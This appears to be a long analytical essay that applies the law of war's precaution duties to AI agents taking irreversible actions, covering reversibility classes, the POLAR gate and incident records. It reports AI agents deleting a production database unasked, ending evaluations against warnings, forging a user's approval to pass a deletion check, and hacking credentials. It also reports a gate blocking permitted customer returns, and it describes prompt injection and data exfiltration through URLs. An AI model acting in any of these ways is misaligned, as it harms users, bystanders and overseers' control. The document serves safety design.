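# Precautionary duties for AI agents taking irreversible actions under uncertainty

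## Precautions in the law of war, and what an AI agent does

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. It requires people who plan an attack to take precautions to spare those who have no part in the fighting. They must check what they are about to hit, choose less harmful methods where they can, and call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Agents delete files, send messages, make payments and publish text, often on incomplete information, and their actions can harm people who never dealt with them. The military rules are one detailed account of what people owe bystanders before taking an irreversible action.

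Suppose a medical clinic has a database of 10,000 patient records, 200 of which are true duplicates because staff entered some patients twice. The manager tells an AI agent to delete the duplicates. The agent can search the database and open, compare and delete records. Many pairs are easy to judge. In others, the surname, address and date of birth match but the first names differ by two letters, which could mean a typing error or a pair of twins. If the agent deletes a record that isn't a duplicate, it destroys that patient's only record, and the clinic has no backup.

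That deletion is an irreversible action because whoever took it cannot fully undo its effects with the means available to them. The patient is a third party, someone affected by the agent's action who is not its user, the organisation that deployed it or the company that built it. She gave no instruction and may not know that the agent exists. If the agent cannot be certain it has the right record, how much checking, restraint and readiness to stop does anyone owe her before the deletion goes through?

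### Distinction and proportionality

Under the law of armed conflict, a party may not attack civilians, who are roughly everyone outside the armed forces, unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and then only for as long as they do. It may attack an object only if the object is a military objective, which must meet two conditions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. All other objects are civilian. A railway bridge that carries ammunition to the front may meet both conditions now but neither after the front moves.

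The principle of distinction requires the parties to distinguish between these categories at all times and to attack only fighters and military objectives. An attacker can violate it without wanting to harm civilians. Attacks are indiscriminate if they bombard a whole district because it contains several separate military objectives, or if they use a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific objective. The clinic's agent would do something similar if it deleted one record from every pair with a matching surname and birth date.

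The principle of distinction limits what a party may attack. Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target by forbidding an attack if the expected harm to them and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack that kills more people than anyone could have foreseen does not break the rule for that reason alone. The rule also permits some civilian deaths, which civilian law would hardly ever do so explicitly.

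Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write the rule as an inequality. Let IH stand for the incidental harm that a decision would cause and MA for the military advantage it would bring. The decision is lawful only if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. The formula makes the logic plain: proportionality sets a ceiling, and several quite different plans may all fall under it. It does not make the rule easy to apply. The law supplies no value for p and no common unit for lives and military gains, and Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers often describe these assessments as qualitative and subjective.

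Distinction and proportionality correspond to different mistakes in the clinic. If the agent deletes the only record of one twin, it has hit the wrong target, which is a failure of distinction. If it correctly deletes a duplicate, but a laboratory had attached a test result to that copy alone, the patient loses the result even though the target was right. Only this second case resembles the incidental harm that proportionality weighs, and accepting some harm of that kind does not justify deleting the wrong record.

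### Article 57, clause by clause

The fullest treaty text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

It opens with a general duty on the parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. Military operations include more than attacks, so the duty also covers moving troops through a town. The clauses that follow concern attacks, and the first three address "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

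People who plan an attack must first do everything feasible to verify the target. Feasible means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. They must establish that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, such as the law gives medical units, and that no other provision of the Protocol forbids the attack. If doubt remains about a person, or about an object normally in civilian use, the Protocol presumes civilian status.

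Planners must next take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. They might choose a more accurate weapon, reduce the explosive effect or attack at a different time of day. This duty applies even to plans that pass the proportionality test. If a commander has two ways to destroy a depot that both pass that test, but one would kill fewer civilians, the commander may not choose between them at random.

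The third clause restates the proportionality rule as an instruction to planners, who must refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not include the word "feasible". A planner may argue that a better check was impracticable, but the text contains no such exception for a planner who expected excessive harm and attacked anyway.

Article 57 next requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause doesn't specify who must do this, so it can apply to people who took no part in the planning, such as a pilot who sees a school bus on the bridge. The article then requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The usual example is a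 surprise attack.

The last of the seven duties applies when an attacker can choose among several military objectives that offer a similar advantage. The attacker must select the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. Article 57 ends with two further paragraphs. One requires reasonable precautions in operations at sea and in the air, and the other bars any reading of the article as permission to attack civilians.

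Under Article 51 of the Protocol, violations by one side do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. That duty does not depend on an agreement between the two armies or on any dealings between the civilian and the attacker. This makes the article a promising model for the patient in the clinic, who has no contract with the agent's developer and no say in the agent's instructions.

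### Which states the rules bind

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that join it, and 175 had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. The Protocol applies only to international conflicts and certain wars of liberation. Its companion for civil wars, Additional Protocol II, is much less detailed and contains no specific rule on proportionality.

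Customary international law fills much of both gaps. It consists of rules that states generally follow and believe the law requires them to follow, and it binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty on the same subject. In 1995 an international conference asked the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to find out which rules of war had become customary. National researchers reported on the practice of nearly 50 states, and the ICRC searched its own archives on nearly 40 conflicts. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who led the project, summarised the results in *Customary law* (2005), published in the International Review of the Red Cross. The study found that distinction, proportionality and six of the seven duties in Article 57 are customary in both international and civil wars. For the seventh, the choice among targets, it found less extensive practice in civil wars and called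 the rule only "arguably" applicable there.

Customary law differs slightly from the treaty. Under Article 57, a mistaken attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", while the customary rule requires each party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. Customary law also states explicitly what the treaty only implies, that each party must do everything feasible to assess whether the harm would be excessive. For an AI agent, this duty to assess may matter as much as the ban on attacks expected to cause excessive harm, because an agent that doesn't estimate harm has no expectation that could trigger the ban.

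Armies often break these rules, but Henckaerts argues in the International Review of the Red Cross that a violation does not undermine a customary rule if the violator makes excuses for it or other states condemn it, since both reactions imply that the rule is valid. The study is still the ICRC's reading of the evidence, and governments have disputed parts of it. James Schoettler notes in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024) that the Bush administration set out its concerns at length in a letter published in 2007. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt has a weaker claim to be custom than the seven duties, because the ICRC left it off its list of rules and the US Department of Defense denied that it was customary until the 2023 revision.

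None of these rules applies, by treaty or by custom, to a clinic tidying its database. Article 57 can at most serve there as a pattern of reasoning, and each part of it must be justified on civilian grounds.

### Tool calls and the execution moment

The model at the centre of an AI agent produces text. Some of that text is requests in a fixed format, each naming a tool and giving the details it needs, such as the delete tool and the number of the record to delete. Software around the model carries out each request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. Each such action is a tool call. The clinic's task might take several hundred tool calls, most of which only read data.

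One organisation, the developer, builds and trains the model. Another, the deployer, uses the agent and sets its permissions, including whether it has a delete tool. Here the deployer is the clinic.

Armed forces divide an attack into comparable stages. Kwik and colleagues summarise this procedure from American and NATO doctrine as a six-step targeting cycle and show which legal test applies at each step.

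| Step | What happens in a military operation | Article 57 tests, as Kwik and colleagues place them | Counterpart in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | The commander works out what the wider campaign needs | None | The manager asks for the duplicates to go |
| 2. Target analysis | Staff identify possible targets and nearby civilians | Verification; choice among targets | The agent searches for matching records and compares them |
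| 3. Capability analysis | Staff compare weapons and methods | Choice of means; proportionality | The agent settles how to remove a duplicate |
| 4. Capability assignment | The commander matches weapons to targets and issues the order | Earlier tests again; warning; cancelling | The agent draws up the list of records to delete |
| 5. Execution | A subordinate commander carries out the attack | Re-checking and cancelling, up to the execution moment | The agent makes the delete call |
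| 6. Assessment | Staff measure the effects and report them | None | The agent reads the result; the clinic reviews the log |

The fifth step includes the execution moment, after which nobody can call the action back. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a missile crew, it is the launch of a missile that has no recall function. Any precaution that could prevent the harm has to come before the execution moment. In the clinic, that moment is when the database permanently carries out the delete call.

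The match is close enough to be useful, but the two processes run very differently. A military order passes from the commander to subordinate commanders, who repeat a smaller version of the cycle before they act, so each handover gives another person a chance to notice an error. The clinic's agent may run steps two to five by itself within seconds, and the misreading that put a twin's record on the list can survive every later check because the same model performs them all. If the agent deletes the records one at a time, it has 200 execution moments and can stop after the first bad sign, whereas if it sends the whole list in a single call, it has only one and cannot learn anything along the way.

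Autonomous weapons are closer to an AI agent than a headquarters is. The ICRC defines them as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. A sensor reading that fits a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, triggers the strike, so the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The March 2026 edition of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, concludes that users must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. It adds that they can do so only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

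The clinic's manager similarly starts the agent without knowing which records it will delete. By the ICRC's reasoning, the manager should consider every deletion the permissions allow, and narrow the permissions until that is manageable. The parallel is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the agent. It can open both files, look for a second identity number and ask the manager about hard cases, whereas a weapon that matches radar signatures cannot ask anyone.

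### From a legal duty to a design norm

A design norm is a requirement on how people train an agent, build it, give it permissions or supervise it. Translating a legal duty into a design norm means asking what the system would need to do to serve the duty's purpose. The duty to verify could become a rule in the delete tool, which would refuse to delete any record that the agent has not opened and compared with the copy it plans to keep. It could become a training objective that teaches the model to stop and ask when two records conflict. Or the clinic could require a member of staff to approve the list of deletions. These norms differ in cost and in the errors they catch, and a deployer might well want more than one.

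Words such as "feasible" and "excessive" leave a judgement to the person on the spot, and turning them into a design norm fixes at least part of the answer beforehand. Kwik and colleagues sketch a weapon system that works this way, though they did not build or test it. Learned components would estimate the likely results of each option, and explicit rules would then test those estimates against the law, so that a reviewer could see which test an option failed. To get the estimates, human annotators would score possible outcomes for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and a statistical model would learn to predict the scores. The weighing that a commander once did at the time of the attack would then rest largely on numbers that other people assigned months earlier.

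In their blueprint, software could take over all of a commander's functions, provided someone shows that it can carry out the legal tests for each phase it handles. The ICRC, by contrast, accepts that machines may perform technical tasks but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that the law can work only through human decisions because states and armed groups are abstract entities.

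On either view, the obligation rests on people, as it does in the clinic. "The agent must verify" means that the people who build and deploy the agent must make sure verification happens, whichever of them is held responsible for a failure. Training a model to be careful is one way to meet that duty, but the duty remains theirs.

A fuller comparison would have to draw on separate literatures. Lawyers have worked out the precautions for human commanders and, more recently, for autonomous weapons. Evidence about software agents comes from incident reports and experiments that were not meant to test Article 57. Connecting the two requires inference at each step, and the inference is weakest where a rule depends on military advantage, which has no obvious equivalent in the clinic.

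## Which actions cannot be undone

Article 57 contains no test of whether an attack is reversible, and one is hardly necessary, since missile strikes kill people and wreck buildings. The designer of an AI agent can't assume that every tool call is irreversible. Most calls in the clinic's task leave nothing to repair, while a few permanently destroy something. Others are harder to classify. The clinic can reverse marking a record as inactive with one click, but it can't take back an email asking a patient how she spells her name. Requiring every precaution before every call would make the agent too slow to be useful, so someone has to sort the calls first.

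### Five classes of tool call

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes Reversibility Classes, a scheme that sorts tool calls into five classes according to what the agent could do to recover from each call with the authority and tools it already has. The scheme assumes that each call does what the agent requested, so it does not cover faulty tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent | Illustration from the clinic |
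|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Opening a record |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private note after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Ordering supplies that the clinic can return for a small fee |
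| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Removing a doctor's access to the database |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Deleting a patient's only record |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A version history or a copy made before the call must contain the full earlier state. The acting party must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Outside parties must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

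The clinic has no backup, so it fails the condition about records. Suppose it starts to log every record it deletes. If only the database supplier can reload records from the log, the deletion still isn't R1, because the clinic has to wait for someone else. And if an outside laboratory looks for a patient's deleted record before it is reloaded, finds nothing and discards her test result, reloading the record won't restore the result.

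Compensation, unlike restoration, leaves a difference behind. Waghmare and Sufi give a small example from SQLite, a widely used database program. When an agent creates a table with automatic numbering and then removes it, SQLite keeps an empty internal table that wasn't there before. The leftover table rarely matters, but the database has not returned to its earlier state, so the registry lists creating a table as R2. Refunds can leave more serious differences, since a buyer who gets the money back may have missed a deadline in the meantime. A refund command does not prove that every consequence is limited, and a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

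Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4. An agent can delete a message it has posted, but the people who read it still know what was in it, and no backup can change that. Under the scheme, a deployer may lower the class of other calls by documenting a reason, such as a reliable backup, but may not lower the class of a disclosure. Many ordinary changes trigger automatic notifications, which makes the boundary less clear. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by whether the acting party can reverse the change itself, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification might choose a higher class.

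The class can also depend on the details of a call. A tool that runs database commands might start at R4, with a rule that lowers the class for commands that only read data. Such rules have to be narrow, because a command that starts with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. Any call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

### Rating 536 tools

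Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. Using ratings drafted with AI assistance, they classed 333 tools as R0, which left 203 that change something. Of those, 115 are R4, 39 are R3, 18 are R2 and 31 are R1. On these ratings, more than half of the tools that change anything can do something irreversible, and an agent could undo or compensate for the effects of fewer than one in four. The ratings describe what each tool could do at its broadest, so they do not measure how often agents cause irreversible effects.

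Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. The rating matched the registry for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The differences often came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery or whether outsiders might be watching. Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, which would give an agent the most freedom to change things. Of the 31 tools the registry put in that class, Sufi confirmed one and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The review was not independent, because Sufi had co-written the scheme and, for 139 of the ratings, simply approved an AI model's proposals in batches. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Even so, a deployer should probably not accept an R1 rating until someone has tried the recovery.

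Many tools already carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. For 61 of those tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. In 20 of these 61 cases, the agent would have to ask under the registry's class but not under the hints. The hints also cannot express compensation.

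To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, one that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads and one that simulates customer service. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Without rerunning the agents, they marked each recorded call at which a gate based on the classes would have paused for approval. Once the agent had read any data in a session, the gate counted any call that could carry data out as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list. This rule can apply even to fetching a web page, which is normally R0, because an attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in the web address.

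In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action, and their gate would have paused before that action every time. A simpler rule that asks for approval before any write would have caught 18 of the 29. The gate caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible leaks, so they are evidence for that choice more than for the five classes. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without the gate asking for approval.

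### When undoing a change erases someone else's work

Restoring a backup works well for undoing an agent's edit to a file that nobody else changes. Waghmare and Sufi also tested files that someone else had changed. Their software saved a copy of a text file, let an agent edit it, and then tried to undo that edit. In some trials, another writer edited the file between the agent's edit and the undo. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit every time, but it also erased the other writer's work in every trial that had any.

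They tried two gentler methods. One restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since, which protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. The other was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes. The merge succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged if both had changed the same line.

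In the database trials, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command then removed the table with the row inside. The database now matched its original state exactly, so a check that looked only for that match would have recorded a success. In Git, which developers use to track versions of their code, a standard undo command removed a colleague's later change from the branch and kept the agent's earlier one.

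Suppose the clinic buys a backup system, the agent deletes a twin's record on Monday, and staff notice on Wednesday. Reloading Monday's database restores the record but erases every allergy and prescription staff have entered since then for all 10,000 patients. Reloading the database is therefore itself irreversible, and it harms patients who were unaffected by the first mistake. A call can also move from R1 to a worse class within hours as other people build on its result.

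A tool should not have a fixed label of reversible or irreversible when the same action can be undone in some cases but not others. Whether unsaved text survives closing a browser tab, for example, depends on the browser and on where the text was typed. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor.

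Waghmare and Sufi say their trials can't show how often recovery fails in practice, because they chose the scenarios to test particular recovery claims and used invented data. They made the edits one after another, so the trials don't cover what happens when two people write at once. Their classifier doesn't make backups or merge files, so the deployer has to handle both. They also say they have not shown that adopting the classes would reduce harm.

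### POLAR and the search for a way back

Researchers were trying to make agents avoid irreversible effects before language models began to use tools. In 2019 work that Waghmare and Sufi cite as a precedent, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty based on relative reachability. Under this penalty, an agent loses reward if its actions make situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty doesn't require a list of dangerous actions, but it counts only what the agent itself can still reach.

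*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) takes a more explicit approach. Before the agent makes a call that would change something, a gate looks for a sequence of other calls that would reverse the effect. If none scores well enough, the gate blocks the original call.

The search relies on a catalogue that a human curator writes for each field of work. For every tool that changes something, the curator records one or more of five relations. Each entry has a weight w, between 0 and 1, that represents the curator's confidence in it. If reversal has a cost, such as a fee, the entry also has a loss weight between 0 and 1.

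| Tier | Relation | Airline example | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the call | None in the airline catalogue | w |
| T2 | The call is reversible while a stated condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another call makes up for it at a cost | Changing flights and paying the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
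| T4 | The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

The score of a whole sequence π is the score of its weakest step:

score(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

where φ(u) is the score of a single step. The gate blocks a call if its best sequence scores below 0.80. If the curator's confidence in a compensating step is 0.9 and the loss weight is 0.1, the step scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the call just passes. With a loss weight of 0.2 it scores 0.72, and the gate blocks it. Because the formula takes the minimum, any number of perfect steps cannot make up for one irreversible step.

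The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are one person's estimates, and the choice of threshold can greatly change the results. Kang and colleagues examined logged decisions for which the search had found at least one candidate. In the airline tasks, only 36.6% of those decisions had a candidate that met the 0.80 threshold, but all had one that met 0.50. The gate also never runs the inverse sequence, so a high score means that the catalogue lists a way to undo the action, which may not work.

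Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They ran each of six small or mid-sized models 150 times with each combination of field and safety method, and measured task reward, a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task correctly. On the airline tasks, the gate raised the rewards of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.29 to 0.47. The two stronger models lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the retail tasks, the gate lowered the rewards of five of the six models, and gpt-oss-120B's fell by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.21. Across all three fields, the gate raised the reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field.

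The record of blocked calls suggests that retail went badly because the gate blocked actions that customers often want. It mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because the catalogue classed them as effects that leave the system. Of the 1,745 calls that the gate blocked across all three fields, 833 were blocked for this reason. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes doesn't need protection from the return. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment can't show how much damage the gate prevented.

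A further test casts doubt on whether the search itself helps. Kang and colleagues restricted the catalogue to exact inverses. The airline catalogue has none, so the gate refused nearly every change. On the model they tested, this raised the reward by 0.087, while the full search raised it by 0.080. The difference is well within the uncertainty, and each gain was measured against a separate baseline. Kang and colleagues accept that the results do not show any benefit from the search beyond conservative refusal. For weak agents that often make changes they shouldn't, most of the benefit may come from refusing.

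The retail result also counts against refusing an action just because it is irreversible. Article 57 permits irreversible acts but specifies what must come before them. An agent would do better to use the classes in the same way, as a signal to check a call further or look for a reversible alternative.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the agent erased the company's entire database in nine seconds. By the agent's later account, it had found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to "fix" the mismatch by deleting the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data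 two days after the deletion.

The agent reportedly had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". That reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, since a model asked to explain its conduct will produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. It does show that the model could classify the action correctly when asked, but neither that ability nor the rule prevented the deletion.

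Under Reversibility Classes, the deletion was R3 at best, because recovery took two days. A gate in the software around the model, with the default settings that Waghmare and Sufi describe, would have paused the call for approval regardless of the model's conclusion about credentials. A written rule depends on the model to recognise when the rule applies, and the PocketOS agent may not have checked its plan against the rule until Crane asked.

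### Destructive actions in developers' own tests

The models' developers also test for destructive actions, and their results suggest that newer models take them less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates from a test for such actions that Anthropic ran on a synthetic backend. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 (the model behind the PocketOS deletion) failed 8.2%, and Mythos Preview (from April 2026) failed 0.8%.

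A test based on transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced much higher figures. When part of the model's output was already filled in, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the situation, so a deployer can't rely on any single figure to predict it.

The same summary describes an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was supposed to end one particular evaluation but ended every evaluation anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic also studied the model's internal activity before destructive actions. Strengthening internal patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening patterns associated with caution had the opposite effect. If this holds for other models, making an agent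 stop and think before an R4 call could help even without an outside gate, though PocketOS is a reason not to rely on it.

The problem persists in later models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internal activity indicated that it represented those actions as transgressions while taking them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show deployers how often GPT-6 Astra takes such actions.

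Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model) in the company's monitored internal traffic. This figure is not comparable with the 0.8%, because most completions involve nothing that the model could destroy or circumvent. It could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions.

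In one of those cases, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 passed it by quoting the user as approving the deletions, though the user had never written those words. Approval has to reach the check by a route the agent doesn't control, because otherwise the agent can write the approval itself.

Anthropic also traced some bad behaviour to its own training. Some training tasks showed the model a login page without giving it the password, and rewarded it for getting past the page. In a later test with similar login pages, all the Claude models tried to guess the credentials every time. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, also attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. The card calls the rewarded behaviour "destructive", although guessing a password deletes nothing. One of the more extreme examples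 was creating new access keys, and Reversibility Classes puts changes to credentials in R3. Anthropic's audit found that around half of its computer-use training environments rewarded hacking or made it possible, and the company removed them from future training until it can improve them.

### Whose position counts

Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by what the party that took it can restore. Under R2, that party also decides whether the remaining difference is acceptable. In POLAR, the curator sets the cost of a compensating step. The person who bears the loss has no say in any of these, or in the working definition of an irreversible action.

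That is reasonable when a company risks only its own data, but at PocketOS other people's plans depended on the data too. During the outage, the rental businesses that used the software lost access to their customer records and bookings, and Crane described three months of reservations as gone. The company recovered its data two days later, but if a traveller had come to collect a car during the outage and the rental desk had found no booking, the recovery would not have restored the trip.

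The same can happen at the clinic even with a perfect backup. Suppose the agent deletes a twin's record on Monday, a doctor prescribes penicillin to the twin on Tuesday because the record listing her allergy is missing, and the manager restores the record on Wednesday. The condition that no outside party has acted on the changed state might still be met, since the doctor works for the clinic.

Under the law of armed conflict, these precautions concern harm to civilians. An attacker must check who is inside a house even if he could easily pay to rebuild it. To apply the same principle to an agent, a designer would have to classify each call from the patient's position as well as the clinic's, asking what the patient could get back, how, and how soon. The patient has no copy of the database and no authority to reload one, and may not know that anything is missing. If the designer considers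 only the clinic's position, a deletion that is R4 for the patient can be classified as R1, and the agent will carry it out without asking anyone.

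## Checking what an action will affect

In the clinic example, the agent deletes one twin's record because it mistakes the record for a duplicate of her sister's. Knowing that a deletion is permanent does not prevent this mistake, so someone also has to check whether the record is a duplicate. Article 57 puts this duty, called target verification, first among those it places on planners.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) discusses systems that propose targets and leave the final decision to a human operator. Verifying a target with these systems involves several decisions, some of which people make months in advance, with no particular target in view. The paper separates these decisions into stages.

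### From a class of targets to one building

| Stage | In an attack | In the clinic | A mistake at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Deciding what class of person or object forces may attack | The manager decides which records may go | "Duplicate" covers a second file that the clinic keeps apart on purpose |
| Choosing the method | Soldiers on the spot, analysts with files, or software with an operator | Exact matching, comparison by a model, or review by staff | Exact matching cannot handle typing errors |
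| Choosing the features | Picking the signs that mark a member of the class, such as a uniform | Surname, address, date of birth | Twins share all three |
| Classifying | The software proposes a target and the operator confirms or rejects it | The agent judges each pair | The agent misreads a birth date |
| Identifying and locating | Finding that target and confirming that it is the right one | The delete call has to reach that record in that database | The call reaches the live database and not a test copy |

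Ordinary combat usually requires only one of the last two stages. A soldier who may attack any member of an enemy army has to classify the man in front of him but doesn't need to learn his name, while a team hunting one named commander only has to identify him. Software that picks a name out of a data set and finds that person somewhere else a week later has to do both, and can make mistakes at both. The clinic's agent also has to do both, because it concludes that record 4,017 is a duplicate and later sends a call that must reach that record.

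Legal writers have mostly illustrated the duty with examples of qualification, such as deciding whether a given bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage, because a failure at any of them can kill a civilian. The standard case is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The attackers mistook the embassy for a different building, so legal review of their intended target, however careful, did not protect the people inside the embassy.

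Wolf also imagines planners who gather extra evidence about a factory and correctly conclude that it is a military objective. To protect the pilots, they order the attack from a very high altitude, from which the factory is hard to tell apart from similar civilian ones, and the bombs hit the civilian factories. If the duty to verify covered only whether the target is a military objective, this sloppiness would be lawful.

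The duty to verify targets in war has two parts, according to a committee that reviewed the bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal on the Yugoslav wars. Its summary, which Wolf quotes, says that before an attack, commanders need "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and assess information about possible targets. During operations, their forces must also "use available technical means to properly identify targets". An agent that studies two records thoroughly and then deletes by row number has done only the first part, because it hasn't checked that the row number matches the record it means to delete.

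### Features that stand in for the real thing

An observer often can't directly see what makes someone a lawful target. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces. His uniform is what Wolf calls a proxy feature, which correlates with membership closely enough to be useful. In the clinic, a record is a duplicate if another record describes the same patient. No field in the database shows that directly, and surname, address and date of birth are all proxies for it.

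Weak proxies can provide strong evidence when combined. Wolf imagines ten features, each only slightly informative, and a 90% probability that a person who shows all ten is a target, falling to perhaps 80% for someone who shows nine. Combining features helps only to the extent that they mislead for different reasons. Twins share a surname, an address and a birth date because they were born into the same household on the same day, so the three matches amount to little more than a single piece of evidence. An agent that only counts matching fields will be confident that the twins' records belong to one person when it should be cautious.

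Wolf's real example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender scored most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and proposed those above a threshold as targets. Operators then reportedly checked only that the person was a man. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration.

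That single check at least uses information the software had not already used to classify the person. It would reveal the error if Lavender had scored a woman too high, but not if it had done so with a male civilian. The alternative, which Wolf calls a plausibility test, is for the operator to look at some of the same data and ask whether the proposal seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole classification in the time available, and operators also tend to trust a machine's proposals too much. A receptionist who approves the agent's list by rereading the same three fields has the same problem, whereas telephoning the patient would give her new information.

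### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. AP (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war and attributes at least one missile to the United States. The intended target was a base next to the school that belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

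CNN reported the history of the target record on 7 July, citing three people familiar with the matter. Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, gives the fullest summary. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school yard. The Americans still based the strike on an old entry.

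Both target databases that the US military used also carried notices that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Senior commanders bypassed the notices for "expediency", a word that The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also quotes from CNN's sources. According to Yuan's summary, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other threats to American forces. Many lower-priority entries were not updated, and some contained intelligence that was ten years old.

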